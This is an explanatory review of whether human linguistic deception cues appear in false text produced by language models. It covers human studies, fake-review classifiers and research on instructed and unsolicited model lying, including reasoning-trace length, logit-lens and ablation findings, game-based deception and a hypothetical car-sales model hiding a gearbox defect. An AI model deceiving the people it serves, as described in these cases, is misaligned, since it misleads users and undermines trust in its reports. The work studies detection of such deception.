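# Whether human linguistic deception cues apply to lies written by language models

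## What human lies look like in text, and what counts as a lie by a language model

Linguistic deception cues are measurable features of speech or writing that differ, on average, between lies and truthful statements. One well-known candidate is less frequent use of the word "I" in lies. Psychologists have collected such cues for decades, and computer scientists have trained classifiers to distinguish fake online reviews from real ones and lies from truths in court transcripts. Nearly all of this research is about lies told by people.

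Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, also produce false text. They learn to predict the likely next word by training on a vast amount of human writing, which includes many lies. Whether the cues also mark a language model's falsehoods depends largely on why they appear in human lies.

### Why lying might change a person's wording

Psychologists have proposed four main causes. One is mental effort. A liar has to invent a story and keep it consistent, which leaves less attention for telling it in a complex way. In *Lying Words* (2003), Newman, Pennebaker and colleagues therefore predicted that liars would use fewer "exclusive" words, such as "but", "except" and "without", which separate what happened from what did not. They also expected liars to use simple motion verbs, such as "walk" and "go", more often because they are easy to string together.

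Emotion is another proposed cause, since people who feel guilty or tense about a lie may unintentionally use more negative words. Another is self-distancing, where liars avoid associating themselves with the statement and so write "I", "me" and "my" less often.

The remaining explanation is that liars have no memory of the events they invent. Someone who makes up a hotel stay, for example, has no memory of the bathroom. According to reality monitoring, a theory that the psychologists Marcia Johnson and Carol Raye set out in 1981, memories of real events carry more sensory and contextual detail than memories of imagined events, and fewer signs of thinking.

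*What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* (Velutharambath, Sassenberg and Klinger, 2025) lists the predictions of these and related theories. Liars should write fewer words and shorter sentences, with more negative emotion and fewer sensory terms, details of time and place, and first-person pronouns.

Cues are less closely tied to their causes than such a list suggests, because word counts don't directly measure guilt or effort. Newman and colleagues suggest that liars may use "I" less often either because they want distance from the statement or because they have no personal experience to report. Either would lower the count of "I", so the count alone can't distinguish between them.

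### How researchers measure a cue

Most of the counting is automatic. LIWC (Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count) is a program that compares each word of a text with lists for categories such as negative emotion or self-reference, and reports what share of the text falls into each category. In the sentence "I walked home but my brother took the bus", two of the nine words are first-person singular pronouns, so the sentence scores 22 percent in that category, and "but" gives it 11 percent for exclusive words. The program ignores context, so it counts "sad" in "I am not sad" as a negative emotion word.

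To express how far lies and truths differ, researchers use the standardised difference, d, which is the gap between two group means divided by the spread within the groups. Suppose that first-person pronouns make up 4.5 percent of the words in truthful statements and 3.5 percent in lies, and that statements within each group vary with a standard deviation of 2.5 points. Then

d = (4.5 − 3.5) / 2.5 = 0.4.

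That effect is respectable by the standards of psychology, but it is a poor basis for accusing anyone of lying. If both groups follow a bell curve and are equally large, a reader who calls every statement below 4 percent a lie will be right about 58 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for random guessing.

The other common measure is the AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a detector ranks a random lie as more suspicious than a random truth. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect detector gives 1. If a single cue's values follow bell curves of equal spread in lies and in truths, AUC = Φ(d/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, so a d of 0.4 gives an AUC of about 0.61. Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on true and invented personal stories in *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language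 Models* and reached an AUC of 0.86. A single cue would need a d of about 1.5 to match that.

### How weak the single cues are

No cue in the human literature regularly comes near 1.5. Newman and colleagues analysed 568 statements from 287 students across five studies. In three of them, students argued both for their real view on abortion and for the opposite view, speaking on video, typing or writing by hand. In another, students described people they liked and people they disliked, once honestly and once pretending to feel the opposite. In the last, half the students took a dollar bill from a book, and then all of them denied the theft to an interrogator.

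Five word categories helped predict lying in more than one analysis. The table gives d for each. A positive value means truth-tellers used the words more, and a negative value means liars did.

| Word category | Abortion, video | Abortion, typed | Abortion, handwritten | Liked and disliked people | Mock theft | Weighted mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusive words | 0.40 | 1.23 | 0.91 | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.54 |
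| First-person singular pronouns | 0.31 | 0.85 | 0.75 | −0.02 | −0.24 | 0.36 |
| Third-person pronouns | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.07 | 0.24 | −0.21 | 0.16 |
| Motion verbs | −0.14 | 0.09 | −0.31 | −0.40 | −0.29 | −0.20 |
| Negative emotion words | −0.19 | −0.27 | −0.42 | 0.40 | −0.33 | −0.15 |

On average, the results favour the predictions about effort, distancing and emotion. The drop in third-person pronouns surprised Newman and colleagues, since earlier work had found that liars referred to others more. But only exclusive words have an effect with the same sign in every study, and that effect is practically zero in the study about liked and disliked people. The mean effect for negative emotion, 0.15, corresponds to an AUC of about 0.54.

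Combining the cues helps somewhat. Newman and colleagues fitted an equation to four of their five studies and tested it on the fifth, leaving out each study in turn. It classified 59, 59 and 67 percent of the statements correctly in the three abortion studies, 53 percent in the study of liked and disliked people and 48 percent in the mock theft. The abortion statements dominated the material, so the equation may capture how students argue for a position on abortion that they do not hold, as Newman and colleagues acknowledge. Their better-known figures, 61 percent overall and 67 percent on abortion, come from an equation fitted to all five studies and tested on the same statements. Human judges who read the 400 abortion statements believed 74 percent of the truthful ones and 71 percent of the lies, so they got 52 percent right, which is no better than chance.

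DePaulo and colleagues published a meta-analysis of 120 studies in the same year, covering 158 verbal and nonverbal cues. About three-quarters of the cues had no relationship with lying, and most of the rest had a weak one. For self-references, the pooled effect size (d) was 0.01, but the twelve estimates behind it ranged from 0.91 in one direction to 0.86 in the other.

Newman and colleagues called that pooled figure premature because the twelve estimates measured different things. Some researchers had counted words like "I" and "me", while others had counted how often the speaker was the subject of the sentence. This is a fair objection to the average, but it does not show that the cue is reliable, because their own five studies used the same word list and the results still ranged from 0.85 to −0.24.

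Some predicted cues also reverse in typed conversation. *On Lying and Being Lied To* (Hancock, Curry and colleagues, 2008) analysed 242 transcripts and found that liars wrote more words than truth-tellers and used more words about seeing and touching. The mental-effort account predicts fewer words, and reality monitoring predicts less sensory language. Liars did refer to themselves less, as the distancing account predicts. Motivated liars avoided causal terms, while unmotivated liars tended to use more negations.

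Later meta-analyses addressed a different question and found more favorable results for automated detection. Hauch and colleagues (2015) pooled studies of computer-counted cues, and Pfründer and colleagues cite the result as confirmation that LIWC is a workable basis for detecting deception. Pfründer and colleagues also report that Loconte and colleagues (2026) pooled 3,653 machine-learning models and found a mean accuracy of 74.4 percent (95 percent confidence interval 71.2 to 77.4).

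An accuracy of 74 percent is well above that of human judges, but it still means roughly one wrong verdict in four. The figure is also for trained classifiers, which can weigh a whole vocabulary at once and pick up whatever separates the lies from the truths in a given collection. A classifier can reach 74 percent even if no single cue is much use alone and the words it relies on have nothing to do with guilt or effort.

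### Two collections of fake reviews by people

The best-known collection of this kind, from *Finding Deceptive Opinion Spam by Any Stretch of the Imagination* (Ott, Choi and colleagues, 2011), shows how that can happen. It contains 800 positive reviews of the 20 most popular hotels in Chicago, half of them truthful and half invented. Other researchers have since had ChatGPT review the same hotels.

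Ott and colleagues hired 400 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, to write the invented half of the reviews. Each worker earned a dollar for looking at a hotel's name and website, imagining that they worked in its marketing department, and writing one review as a delighted guest. The truthful half came from TripAdvisor. The researchers started with 6,977 reviews and removed any that were below five stars, not in English, very short, or by first-time authors, who seemed more likely to write fake reviews. From the remaining 2,124 they drew 400, 20 for each hotel, with lengths similar to those of the invented reviews.

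Nobody had checked that the TripAdvisor reviewers had stayed at the hotels. According to Science News' *In online reviews, patterns in vocabulary can betray deceit* (2011), Ott and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with reviews from Hotels.com, which accepts them only from people who have booked through it.

Three student volunteers judged 160 of the reviews and got 62, 57 and 53 percent right. One of them labelled fewer than 12 percent of the reviews as fake. The classifiers did far better. Ott and colleagues tested each one on hotels that it had not met in training, and compared several kinds of input:

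| Input to the classifier | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Parts of speech (rates of nouns, verbs, pronouns and so on) | 73.0% |
| LIWC categories | 76.8% |
| Single words | 88.4% |
| Single words and word pairs | 89.6% |
| LIWC categories, single words and word pairs | 89.8% |

The psychological categories add almost nothing once the classifier has the words themselves; the last two rows do not differ significantly. The useful words were often specific to these hotel reviews. "Chicago", "Hilton", "luxury", "vacation" and "my husband" pointed to an invented review, while "floor", "bathroom", "small" and the dollar sign pointed to a truthful one. This is a human-trained detector, meaning a classifier fitted to truthful and deceptive texts by people. Much of what it picked up is how people paid to invent reviews imagine a stay in Chicago, so it is not surprising that such detectors tend to lose accuracy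 on other collections of human lies.

Some of the evidence fits reality monitoring theory. As the theory predicts, truthful reviewers described the hotel's layout and fittings, while the hired writers focused on things outside the hotel, such as the business trip or the husband. The invented reviews also had more verbs and pronouns, as imaginative writing does.

Two cues were reversed. The hired writers used more positive and fewer negative emotion words than real guests, and "I" was among the strongest signs of a fake. Ott and colleagues attribute the emotion result to the task, which was to praise the hotel. They speculate that the writers stressed their own presence to seem credible, which would explain the pronouns. That may well be right, but a theory that liars avoid "I" to gain distance, except when they add it to gain credibility, fits any result.

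Experienced TripAdvisor reviewers wrote the truthful reviews and Mechanical Turk workers wrote the fake ones, so some of the 89.8 percent accuracy may reflect who was writing rather than whether they were lying.

Salminen, Mustak and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding deception in the online marketplace*, avoided that problem by having the same people write both kinds of review. They collected 3,070 reviews from 307 people in the United Kingdom. Each participant wrote five about brands that do not exist, such as a "Zorkia" phone and an "Ogli" shoe, and five about real products or services from the same categories. Before training most of their classifiers, they replaced every brand name with a random string so that the classifiers could not use the names to identify the fake reviews.

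A classifier using only LIWC categories reached 67.5 percent accuracy. BERT, a pre-trained language model that Salminen and colleagues adapted to the task, reached 82.6 percent with an AUC of 0.91. Real reviews were longer and contained more numbers and quantities. Invented ones contained more negations and, contrary to what reality monitoring predicts, slightly more perceptual words. First-person singular pronouns, a strong marker of the Chicago fakes, are not among the categories that differed significantly.

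Invented reviews did score higher than real ones on negative emotion words. On the rescaled measure that Salminen and colleagues used, the means were 0.67 for invented reviews and 0.31 for real ones, with standard deviations of 1.05 and 0.59. This gives a d of about 0.42, one of the larger differences in the data, and it seems to support the guilt explanation.

The negative emotion words in invented reviews probably don't come from guilt about lying. Participants could choose whether to praise or complain, and 41 percent of the invented reviews were negative overall, against 13 percent of the real ones. People who invent a complaint about a phone use angry words whether or not they feel bad about lying. In the Chicago collection, where participants were told to write praise, the invented reviews contained fewer negative emotion words than the real ones. Across the two collections, emotion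 words were more closely related to the kind of review than to whether it was invented.

### What counts as a lie by a language model

In all these studies the researchers set the task, so they could rely on the writers knowing whether they were lying. Velutharambath and colleagues base their definition on that knowledge, calling a text deceptive when it misrepresents what its author believes, whether or not the text is true. Under this definition, repeating an error in good faith is not lying, but someone who thinks the Sun circles the Earth and writes the opposite to look educated is deceiving the reader, even though the sentence is true.

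That definition is hard to apply to a language model because we cannot take the model's beliefs for granted. A model can produce false text in at least three ways, and how likely the cues are to appear differs for each.

A strategic lie is a statement a model makes to mislead, when other evidence shows that the model represents the opposite as true. Suppose a company gives a model that sells its used cars an inspection report that mentions a cracked gearbox. The model writes to a buyer that the gearbox is in perfect order. In a separate session, with no sale at stake, the same model summarises the same report and lists the crack. Strategic lies are the closest counterpart to human lies, and the evidence for them comes from outside the false statement.

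Text by a language model is inherently false when it claims an experience the model never had. If ChatGPT writes "we loved the view from our room on the 23rd floor", the sentence is false regardless of who asked for it or why. The person who posts the review may be a fraud or a researcher building a dataset, but the model need not have any intention to deceive.

A hallucination is a false statement that a model produces by error, with no sign that the model represents the truth. *Beyond Misinformation* (Shao, 2025) attributes such errors to the way models generate likely continuations of text, which can be wrong. One of its examples is Air Canada's chatbot, which gave a customer misleading information about bereavement fares and cost him money. Under the belief-based definition, a hallucination resembles an honest mistake. If human deception cues come from knowing that one is lying, there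 is no reason to expect them in hallucinations.

A reader may not be able to tell from the wording whether a false statement is a strategic lie or a hallucination. "The gearbox is in perfect order" could be a strategic lie, or a hallucination by a model that never received the report on the gearbox.

Inherently false text also makes it harder to isolate the effects of lying. People can write both truthful and false hotel reviews, but any review by a model that claims a stay is false. Researchers who compare machine-written reviews with those of real guests therefore mix an authorship effect (whether a person or a model wrote the text) with a veracity effect (whether the text is true). To isolate the veracity effect, they have to hold the author constant, for instance by comparing a model's lies with truthful statements by the same model.

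### Three ways a human cue could appear in machine text

Researchers might find a human deception cue, such as a shortage of exclusive words, in a model's falsehoods. This could have three explanations, each with different implications for when the cue will appear again.

Lies by language models may show the same cue as human lies because they have the same cause. The usual explanation for why people use fewer exclusive words when they lie is that keeping up a false story takes attention they would otherwise give to qualifications. If producing a falsehood also used some limited resource inside a language model, its text might become simpler for a similar reason. The cue should then be stronger when the lie is harder to sustain, and it should appear in strategic lies on any topic. It should be absent from hallucinations, where the model is not withholding a truth that it represents.

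Imitation could produce a cue without any such resource. A model learns from text that includes fake reviews, novels with lying characters, and popular advice on how to spot a lie. Asked for a fake review, it may reproduce the habits of people who write them. The cue would then vary with the genre, with more "I" in an invented hotel review and perhaps less in a false statement about abortion. A model could also copy mistaken beliefs about lying, so that the liars it writes fidget and hedge in ways that real liars do not. Changing the instructions might be enough to remove the pattern.

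An unrelated cause may also produce the same result. Developers train chatbots to be helpful and pleasant, and a cheerful tone brings positive emotion words with it. The hired writers in Chicago also used many positive words, because their instructions called for praise. A detector that had learned from those writers to distrust enthusiasm could correctly flag a chatbot's review as false while responding only to the chatbot's usual tone. Running the same detector on accurate text by the same chatbot, such as a summary of a hotel's real facilities, would test for this. If the detector rates the summary as equally suspicious, it has picked up an authorship effect.

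## Whether lying costs a language model effort that shows in its text

Psychologists' cognitive load account of deception holds that lying takes effort, which leaves a liar less attention for wording. Cognitive load is the demand that a task places on a person's reasoning and short-term memory. We can partly check whether the account applies to a language model by counting how much computation the model uses for each word.

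### Why lying is harder for people

Suppose a man spent the evening in a bar and tells his wife he worked late. He has to invent a task that kept him at the office and stop himself from mentioning the bar. If she asks who else was working, his answer has to fit what he has already said. He also watches her face for doubt and tries to look relaxed. If he had really worked late, he would mostly just have to remember the evening.

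*Both High Cognitive Load and Transcranial Direct Current Stimulation*, an experimental study, links the steps of lying to three mental functions. Liars use working memory to keep the truth in mind while they make up a response, inhibitory control to hold the truth back, and task switching to move between the truth and the lie.

The account therefore predicts shorter, simpler lies with fewer exclusive words such as "but" and "except". Each exclusive word gives the liar more to keep consistent. "Everyone had left except Maria" commits him to Maria having stayed and everyone else having left, and his wife may know Maria and ask her.

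The human evidence for these predictions is mixed. Exclusive words were the most consistent cue in the five studies by Newman and colleagues, but liars in Hancock and colleagues' typed conversations wrote more words than truth-tellers.

Psychologists have argued most about whether interviewers can exploit the mental effort of lying. Vrij, Fisher and Blank (2017), in *A cognitive approach to lie detection*, pooled studies of three techniques: giving interviewees extra mental work, encouraging them to say more, and asking unexpected questions. Accuracy with these techniques was 67 percent for both truths and lies, higher than with standard interviews. Levine, Blair and Carpenter (2018), in *A critical look at meta-analytic evidence for the cognitive approach*, objected that the analysis confounded different outcome measures, benefited from unusual control groups and relied on unreliable data.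 According to *The Science of Lie Detection by Verbal Cues*, a review of the field, Levine and colleagues' reanalysis found a much smaller advantage, and the most favourable results came from the least reliable data.

A defender of the account can reply that lying may be harder even if interviewers are bad at exploiting that difficulty. The evidence that lying takes extra effort comes largely from response times. Morales, Dominik and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning-Token Spikes Under Prompted Untruthful Responses in Large Language Models*, cite a 2017 meta-analysis and later work in which people took longer to respond when they lied.

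This reply is reasonable, but it leaves open when the effort should appear. Williams and colleagues (2013), in *Telling Lies*, complained that the account did not explain in any depth why lying is harder. Nor may it always be harder, since *A reverse order interview does not aid deception detection regarding intentions* suggests that liars and truth-tellers may face similar demands when they explain what they plan to do. Rehearsal is another problem, because a liar who has prepared a story has already invented it. Walczyk, Igou and colleagues (2013), in *Advancing Lie Detection by Inducing Cognitive Load on Liars*, assess load-based techniques partly by how easily rehearsal defeats them.

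Even in people, some of the effort of lying may slow the response without leaving a trace in the wording. Someone who needs another minute to write a false statement can usually take it, and the reader sees only the finished statement.

### What a transformer spends on each token

Nearly all current chatbots use a design called the transformer, which writes one token at a time. A token is a word or a piece of a word. To choose the next one, the model represents each token so far as a vector, which is a long list of numbers, and passes these vectors through a fixed stack of layers. Each layer has an attention module, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a module called an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which transforms the vector at each position. Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Lie?*, write the step as

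hᵢ⁽ˡ⁾ = hᵢ⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾ + aᵢ⁽ˡ⁾ + mᵢ⁽ˡ⁾

where hᵢ⁽ˡ⁾ is the vector for token i after layer l, and a and m are what the attention module and the MLP add to it. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks a token using these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

The cost of this is easy to estimate. A model's parameters are the numbers it learned in training, and in a dense model all of them take part in producing every token. Each parameter mostly does one multiplication and one addition per token, so a model with N parameters spends about 2N operations. For a model with 70 billion parameters, that is

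2 × 70 × 10⁹ = 1.4 × 10¹¹ operations per token.

The model performs about 1.4 × 10¹¹ operations for each token of the name whether it completes "The capital of Australia is" with "Canberra" or "Sydney". Attention adds more operations as the preceding text gets longer, but their number does not depend on whether the text is true.

Inventing a lie doesn't leave a model with less computation for choosing its next words, which rules out the most direct way effort could affect wording. A model that has just invented a late meeting still has all 1.4 × 10¹¹ operations available for the next token, including the "but" that would start a qualification. Dombrowski and Corlouer (2024) similarly conclude in *An Information-Theoretic Study of Lying in LLMs* that many signs of mental effort in human liars may not apply to models, because a model uses the same number of operations and the same memory for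 each token it processes.

A lie could still take more effort than a truthful answer, either because the model writes more tokens before it answers or because it uses more of the fixed computation.

### Longer reasoning before the answer

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they give a final answer, though users often see only a summary of it or nothing at all. Each reasoning token requires another 2N operations, where N is the number of parameters, so a long stretch of reasoning is a model's closest equivalent to the pause a person may make before lying.

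Morales and colleagues tested whether lying makes the trace longer. They gave three models 210 multiple-choice questions with four options each, and repeated the set many times. Some questions required applying a rule, others asked what most people believe, and others asked what someone should do. The researchers used three instructions, which told the model to play a truth-teller, a liar, or a "bullshitter", someone who speaks without regard for whether a statement is true. The models followed the instructions to tell the truth or lie at least 96 percent of the time, and the researchers excluded the answers where they did not.

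| Model | Reasoning tokens, truth compared with lie | Reasoning tokens, truth compared with "bullshit" | Correct answers under the "bullshit" instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-e4b | 10.3% fewer | 9.4% fewer | 11.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 50.9% fewer | 51.8% fewer | 76.1% |
| Qwen-3.5-9b | 68.0% fewer | 75.3% fewer | 41.2% |

Qwen used about 320 reasoning tokens on truthful answers for every 1,000 it used on lies. With 9 billion parameters, that is roughly 5.8 × 10¹² operations for the truth and 1.8 × 10¹³ for the lie. The figures for Gemma understate the gap because they leave out answers it gave without reasoning. Gemma skipped reasoning in 28.4 percent of cases when told to be truthful and in 5.8 percent when told to lie.

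Lying on instruction can take a model more computation, but the "bullshit" condition makes it hard to say why. All three models used more tokens in that condition than when telling the truth, and Qwen used 29 percent more than when lying. Morales and colleagues had expected the condition to need the fewest tokens, since a speaker who doesn't care about the truth has nothing to suppress.

One reason may be that the model had conflicting instructions, one to ignore the truth and another to think carefully. In some traces, the model also considered what a liar or bullshitter is supposed to do, or whether the request was a test of its safety training. Interpreting a strange instruction takes tokens, but that effort is different from the effort of hiding something.

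The question format is another problem, because each question had one right answer and three wrong ones. A truthful model only had to find the right answer, while a lying model also had to choose among the wrong ones. Some traces show the model comparing false options to find the most convincing one. The account of human lying also includes choosing a lie, but two-option questions would show how much of the extra length comes from that choice.

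Longer traces also appear when nobody tells the model to lie. In *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (Taylor and Bergen, 2025), 18 models played simple two-player games. One was Matching Pennies, in which each player picks one of two options, and one player wins if the choices match while the other wins if they differ. The model also sent its opponent a message about its choice, so it could gain by announcing one option and playing the other.

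Four of the models wrote reasoning traces, and these were significantly longer when the message misrepresented the choice. Taylor and Bergen had not planned this analysis, and it does not show that deception caused the extra length. Working through how the opponent will respond makes a trace longer, and it may also lead the model to mislead.

Another experiment complicates the link between long reasoning and lying. In *Think Before You Lie*, Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2026) gave models dilemmas in which being honest meant losing something. In one, a manager praises someone for a teammate's analysis, and correcting the manager means losing a raise. The model either answered at once or deliberated first, in some runs for a set number of sentences between 1 and 64. Models chose honesty more often after deliberating, and longer deliberation generally made them more honest. By contrast,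 the human studies they cite found that people were less honest when they had time to think.

The two results are compatible. Morales and colleagues fixed whether the model lied and measured the length of the trace, while Yuan and colleagues varied the length and measured whether the model chose deception. If honesty is the model's default, it may need extra steps to deceive, but extra steps may also give it more chances to return to honesty. Yuan and colleagues found some support for such a default because deceptive choices flipped more often than honest ones when they reworded the dilemma or sampled a new answer.

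A long trace, however, is ambiguous evidence of a lie, partly because typical length differs greatly between models. In *Lie to Me* (2026), which studied whether traces acknowledge hints that models received, the median ranged from 827 tokens for one model to 3,818 for another, and longer traces were not consistently more or less faithful. Morales and colleagues compared average lengths over the same questions and have not tested whether length can identify an individual lie.

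### Extra work inside the fixed computation

A model that answers immediately performs the same number of operations for a lie as for the truth, but the operations may do different things. Researchers can look for such differences with the logit lens, a method that converts the vector at an intermediate layer into token probabilities as though it came from the last layer. These probabilities roughly indicate which answer the model would give if it stopped at that layer.

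Dombrowski and Corlouer used this method on models that completed factual statements, once under an instruction to be truthful and once under an instruction to lie. They kept only the statements that a model could complete correctly when asked to. The probabilities settled on the final answer in earlier layers when the model told the truth, and later when it lied. Lies also had higher entropy, a measure of how widely the probability is spread over different tokens:

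H = −Σ p ln p

where p is the probability of each token. The parallel with people who hesitate before a lie is appealing, but higher entropy can arise without any effort. If a model puts all its probability on "Canberra", the entropy is 0. If it divides the probability equally between "Sydney", "Melbourne" and "Perth", the entropy is ln 3, or about 1.1. As Dombrowski and Corlouer acknowledge, a question usually has more false answers than true ones. They describe the work as exploratory, and the difference was much weaker in one of their three datasets.

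Other measurements of entropy don't show a consistent direction. *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) uses three datasets to compare the average entropy per token in four experimental conditions with a baseline. For a model labelled OSS, the average was above the baseline in all twelve comparisons. For Qwen, it was below the baseline on two datasets and above it on the third. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) gives a more basic reason for caution. Entropy measures the model's confidence in what it generates, so both a hallucination and an honest "I don't know" can have low entropy.

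Huan and colleagues went further by disabling parts of a model to find which ones are necessary for lying. They worked mainly with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model with 32 layers, and gave it prompts such as "Tell a lie. What is the capital of Australia?" The chat software inserts a few formatting tokens with no content between the question and the answer. In one example, the logit lens showed "Canberra" at the question mark, then several incorrect cities at a formatting token, and finally the answer "Melbourne".

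That sequence looks much like a person recalling the truth and then replacing it. However, the logit lens also showed answers forming early when the model told the truth, so early answers alone don't indicate lying.

The stronger evidence comes from an experiment in which Huan and colleagues switched off the MLPs at the formatting tokens in the first half of the network. The model became much worse at lying and often gave the correct answer instead, but it could mostly still answer truthfully. The researchers also found that information from the subject of the question ("Australia") reached the formatting tokens at around layer 10, and information from the instruction to lie reached them at around layers 11 and 12. The result reached the last position before the answer at around layer 13. A second model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, showed a similar pattern in somewhat later layers.

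This is good evidence that an instructed lie involves processing that a truthful answer doesn't need. It is less clear whether that processing is specific to lying, because Huan and colleagues compared lies with truthful answers. A model told to name Australia's second-largest city must also combine the subject with the instruction and move away from the obvious answer. If disabling the same parts of the model also disrupted that task, those parts would be handling unusual instructions in general.

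### Keeping a story straight

Staying consistent is a large part of what makes lying hard for people. If a man lies about working late and mentions Maria, he has to remember that detail next week. This is easier for a chatbot because the whole conversation is part of its input, and it processes that text again, or reads stored results from it, each time it writes a token. If it has told a buyer that a car's gearbox is in perfect order, that sentence is still in its input ten questions later, provided the conversation isn't too long for the model to process. Models do contradict themselves, but not because they have forgotten the story as a person would.

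A model may not have a truth to hide. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan et al., 2023) illustrates this with the game of twenty questions, in which one player thinks of an object and the other tries to identify it with yes-or-no questions. A person who plays honestly picks an object, say a teapot, and checks each answer against it.

In a guessing game, a chatbot asked to think of an object without naming it does not have to pick one. It can just give answers that fit its earlier ones. If it has said that the object is not alive and is smaller than a car, a teapot, a shoe or a violin would still fit. When the player gives up, the chatbot names something that fits, and it might name something else if the player reran the last step. *Demystifying the oracle* (2026) describes a classroom version of the game and compares the chatbot's behavior to a party variant described by the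 physicist John Wheeler, in which the answer emerges from the questions.

When such a model writes "I'm thinking of an object", the statement may be false, but the model has no secret object to avoid revealing or to keep its answers consistent with. Similarly, when it invents a hotel stay, it has no memory of a different weekend to hide, and each new detail only has to fit the details already in the text.

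The twenty questions example applies less well to strategic lies. The car's inspection report, which mentions the cracked gearbox, is in the model's input, so there is a specific truth that the model has to avoid stating. A reasoning model can also commit to an object in twenty questions by writing "teapot" in its trace, if the software keeps the trace available for later turns. Load is therefore a more plausible explanation for strategic lies than for inherently false text.

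The listener also matters less to a lying model than to a human liar. A model can't see the listener frown, although it can respond to doubts the listener types. Pacchiardi and colleagues note in *How to Catch an AI Liar* (2023) that lying models tend to double down when questioned.

### Whether the effort reaches the final text

The most consistent sign of effort in these experiments is a longer reasoning trace, which comes before the final text. In the study by Morales and colleagues, the final text was a single letter whether the model lied or not. In a longer answer, extra reasoning might even reverse the predicted cue, because a model that uses its trace to plan a lie and check it for contradictions could produce a more detailed and carefully qualified story than one that simply answers.

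Lying could more plausibly affect the text by taking up part of the fixed computation available for each token. If several layers are used to replace "Canberra" with "Melbourne", fewer may remain for shaping the sentence around it. That could make the wording simpler, most likely near the start of the lie, since the model can draw on the lie already written when it produces later tokens. This is speculation, and neither Huan and colleagues nor Dombrowski and Corlouer measured whether the models' lies were simpler in style.

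Evidence on length does not settle whether lying takes a language model more effort. A 2024 hackathon report cited by Morales and colleagues found that GPT-3.5-turbo, which does not write a separate reasoning trace, produced fewer tokens when it was deceptive. This is consistent with the load account, but an instruction to deceive can change the length of an answer for many other reasons. Later comparisons found that machine-written lies were longer and more formal than human ones, which may only reflect how chatbots write.

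A fairer test would use a model that answers without a reasoning trace and have it tell increasingly difficult lies on the same topic, for instance by adding known facts that the lie has to fit. If effort is the cause, exclusive words such as "but" and "except" should become rarer as the lies get harder, and truthful answers that must fit the same number of facts should change less. Without such a result, the load account gives no good reason to expect fewer of these words in a model's lies, though imitation of human liars could still reduce them.

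## Emotion words and first-person pronouns

The emotion and self-distancing accounts describe separate mechanisms, so a liar may use more negative emotion words without using "I" less often, or vice versa. Both patterns reverse in some people, so a language model that imitates human liars has no single pattern to copy.

### Guilt and fear in human lies

According to the emotion account, liars feel guilty or afraid of getting caught while they tell the story, so words like "worried" or "awful" appear where the subject doesn't call for them, an effect psychologists call leakage.

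But liars also choose emotion words on purpose, to express whatever emotion suits the lie. For example, the writers Ott and colleagues hired to praise Chicago hotels sounded more delighted than real guests.

*Culture moderates changes in linguistic self-presentation and detail provision when deceiving others* (Taylor, Larner and colleagues, 2017) reports a similar reversal, although the researchers didn't ask anyone to sound positive. They recruited 320 people through community and religious centres in North West England. Each person wrote one true and one false account, then tried to fool a partner about which was which. The researchers promised £5 to each successful liar and another £5 to the liar's centre. Half the participants wrote about experiences, and the other half argued for a view they held strongly and then for the opposite view.

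When people argued for a view they didn't hold, positive emotion words rose by 0.75 percentage points and negative ones fell by 0.57, a combined effect of about half a standard deviation. The leakage account predicts the opposite. Lies about experiences showed no reliable difference in emotion words.

Taylor and colleagues suggest that the liars chose positive language strategically, though they call this speculative. The task could explain the drop in negative words more simply. Someone who is angry about smoking in public places has angry things to say about it, but may have few when defending it. A supporter of the emotion account could also object that participants had little to feel guilty about, because the researchers had given them permission to lie. This objection is fair, but it also applies to most laboratory studies of lying, including those that found more negative words.

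### Why liars might avoid "I", and when they don't

"I locked the office at nine" commits the speaker to having been there, while "The office closed at nine" does not. A liar who wants to avoid responsibility may therefore prefer the second sentence. A liar who was never at the office may also write it because they have no memory of locking up.

Liars may also add "I" to seem credible, as Ott and colleagues suggested about their hired writers. *Linguistic indicators for predicting the veracity of online health rumors* sets out both this argument and the argument that liars avoid "I" to distance themselves from the lie. Contrary to its hypothesis, the study found fewer first-person pronouns in rumours than in true information, and it attributed the result to distancing. This explanation is doubtful because many people who write or repeat a health rumour believe it, so they have no lie to distance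 themselves from.

Taylor and colleagues found that the direction of the pronoun cue also depends on culture. Their participants were Black African, South Asian, White European and White British, with 80 people in each group. They expected liars from individualist cultures, which emphasise personal autonomy, to protect themselves by saying "I" less and "they" more, and liars from collectivist cultures, which put the group first, to keep family and friends out of the lie by saying "I" more and "they" less.

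Lies about experiences followed this prediction. Black African participants increased their use of first-person pronouns the most when they lied, and White British participants used them least. Third-person pronouns showed roughly the opposite trend. Lies about opinions did not show this pattern.

The effect is small. The correlation between a participant's group and the change in first-person pronouns was −0.15, which accounts for about 2 percent of the variation. Taylor and colleagues also inferred each group's collectivism from an earlier meta-analysis instead of measuring it in their participants. Three of the four groups were first-generation immigrants writing in English, although checks of readability and sentence structure found no differences that would explain the result.

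The study is better evidence against a universal pronoun rule than for any particular rule about culture. It also raises a problem for Scientific Content Analysis, a method popular with US federal and military agencies. Investigators who use it treat first-person, past-tense statements as a sign of truth, so someone who says "I" more often when lying would look more honest to them.

### What sets these rates in a language model

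A model writes "I" or "wonderful" when the preceding text makes that word likely, which depends mostly on the kind of text. A hotel review in a guest's voice needs "I" or "we" in nearly every sentence, while a list of the hotel's facilities needs neither, whether the content is true or false.

The prompt also affects pronoun use. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, gave Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 eight messages about subjects such as chest pains, cryptocurrency and old honey, each ending with "What do you think?" Six of the eight replies began with "I". An instruction can also remove pronouns. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* reports that people used more second-person pronouns in debates than GPT-4, an OpenAI model, but the researchers had told GPT-4 not to address its opponent directly unless the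 opponent did so first.

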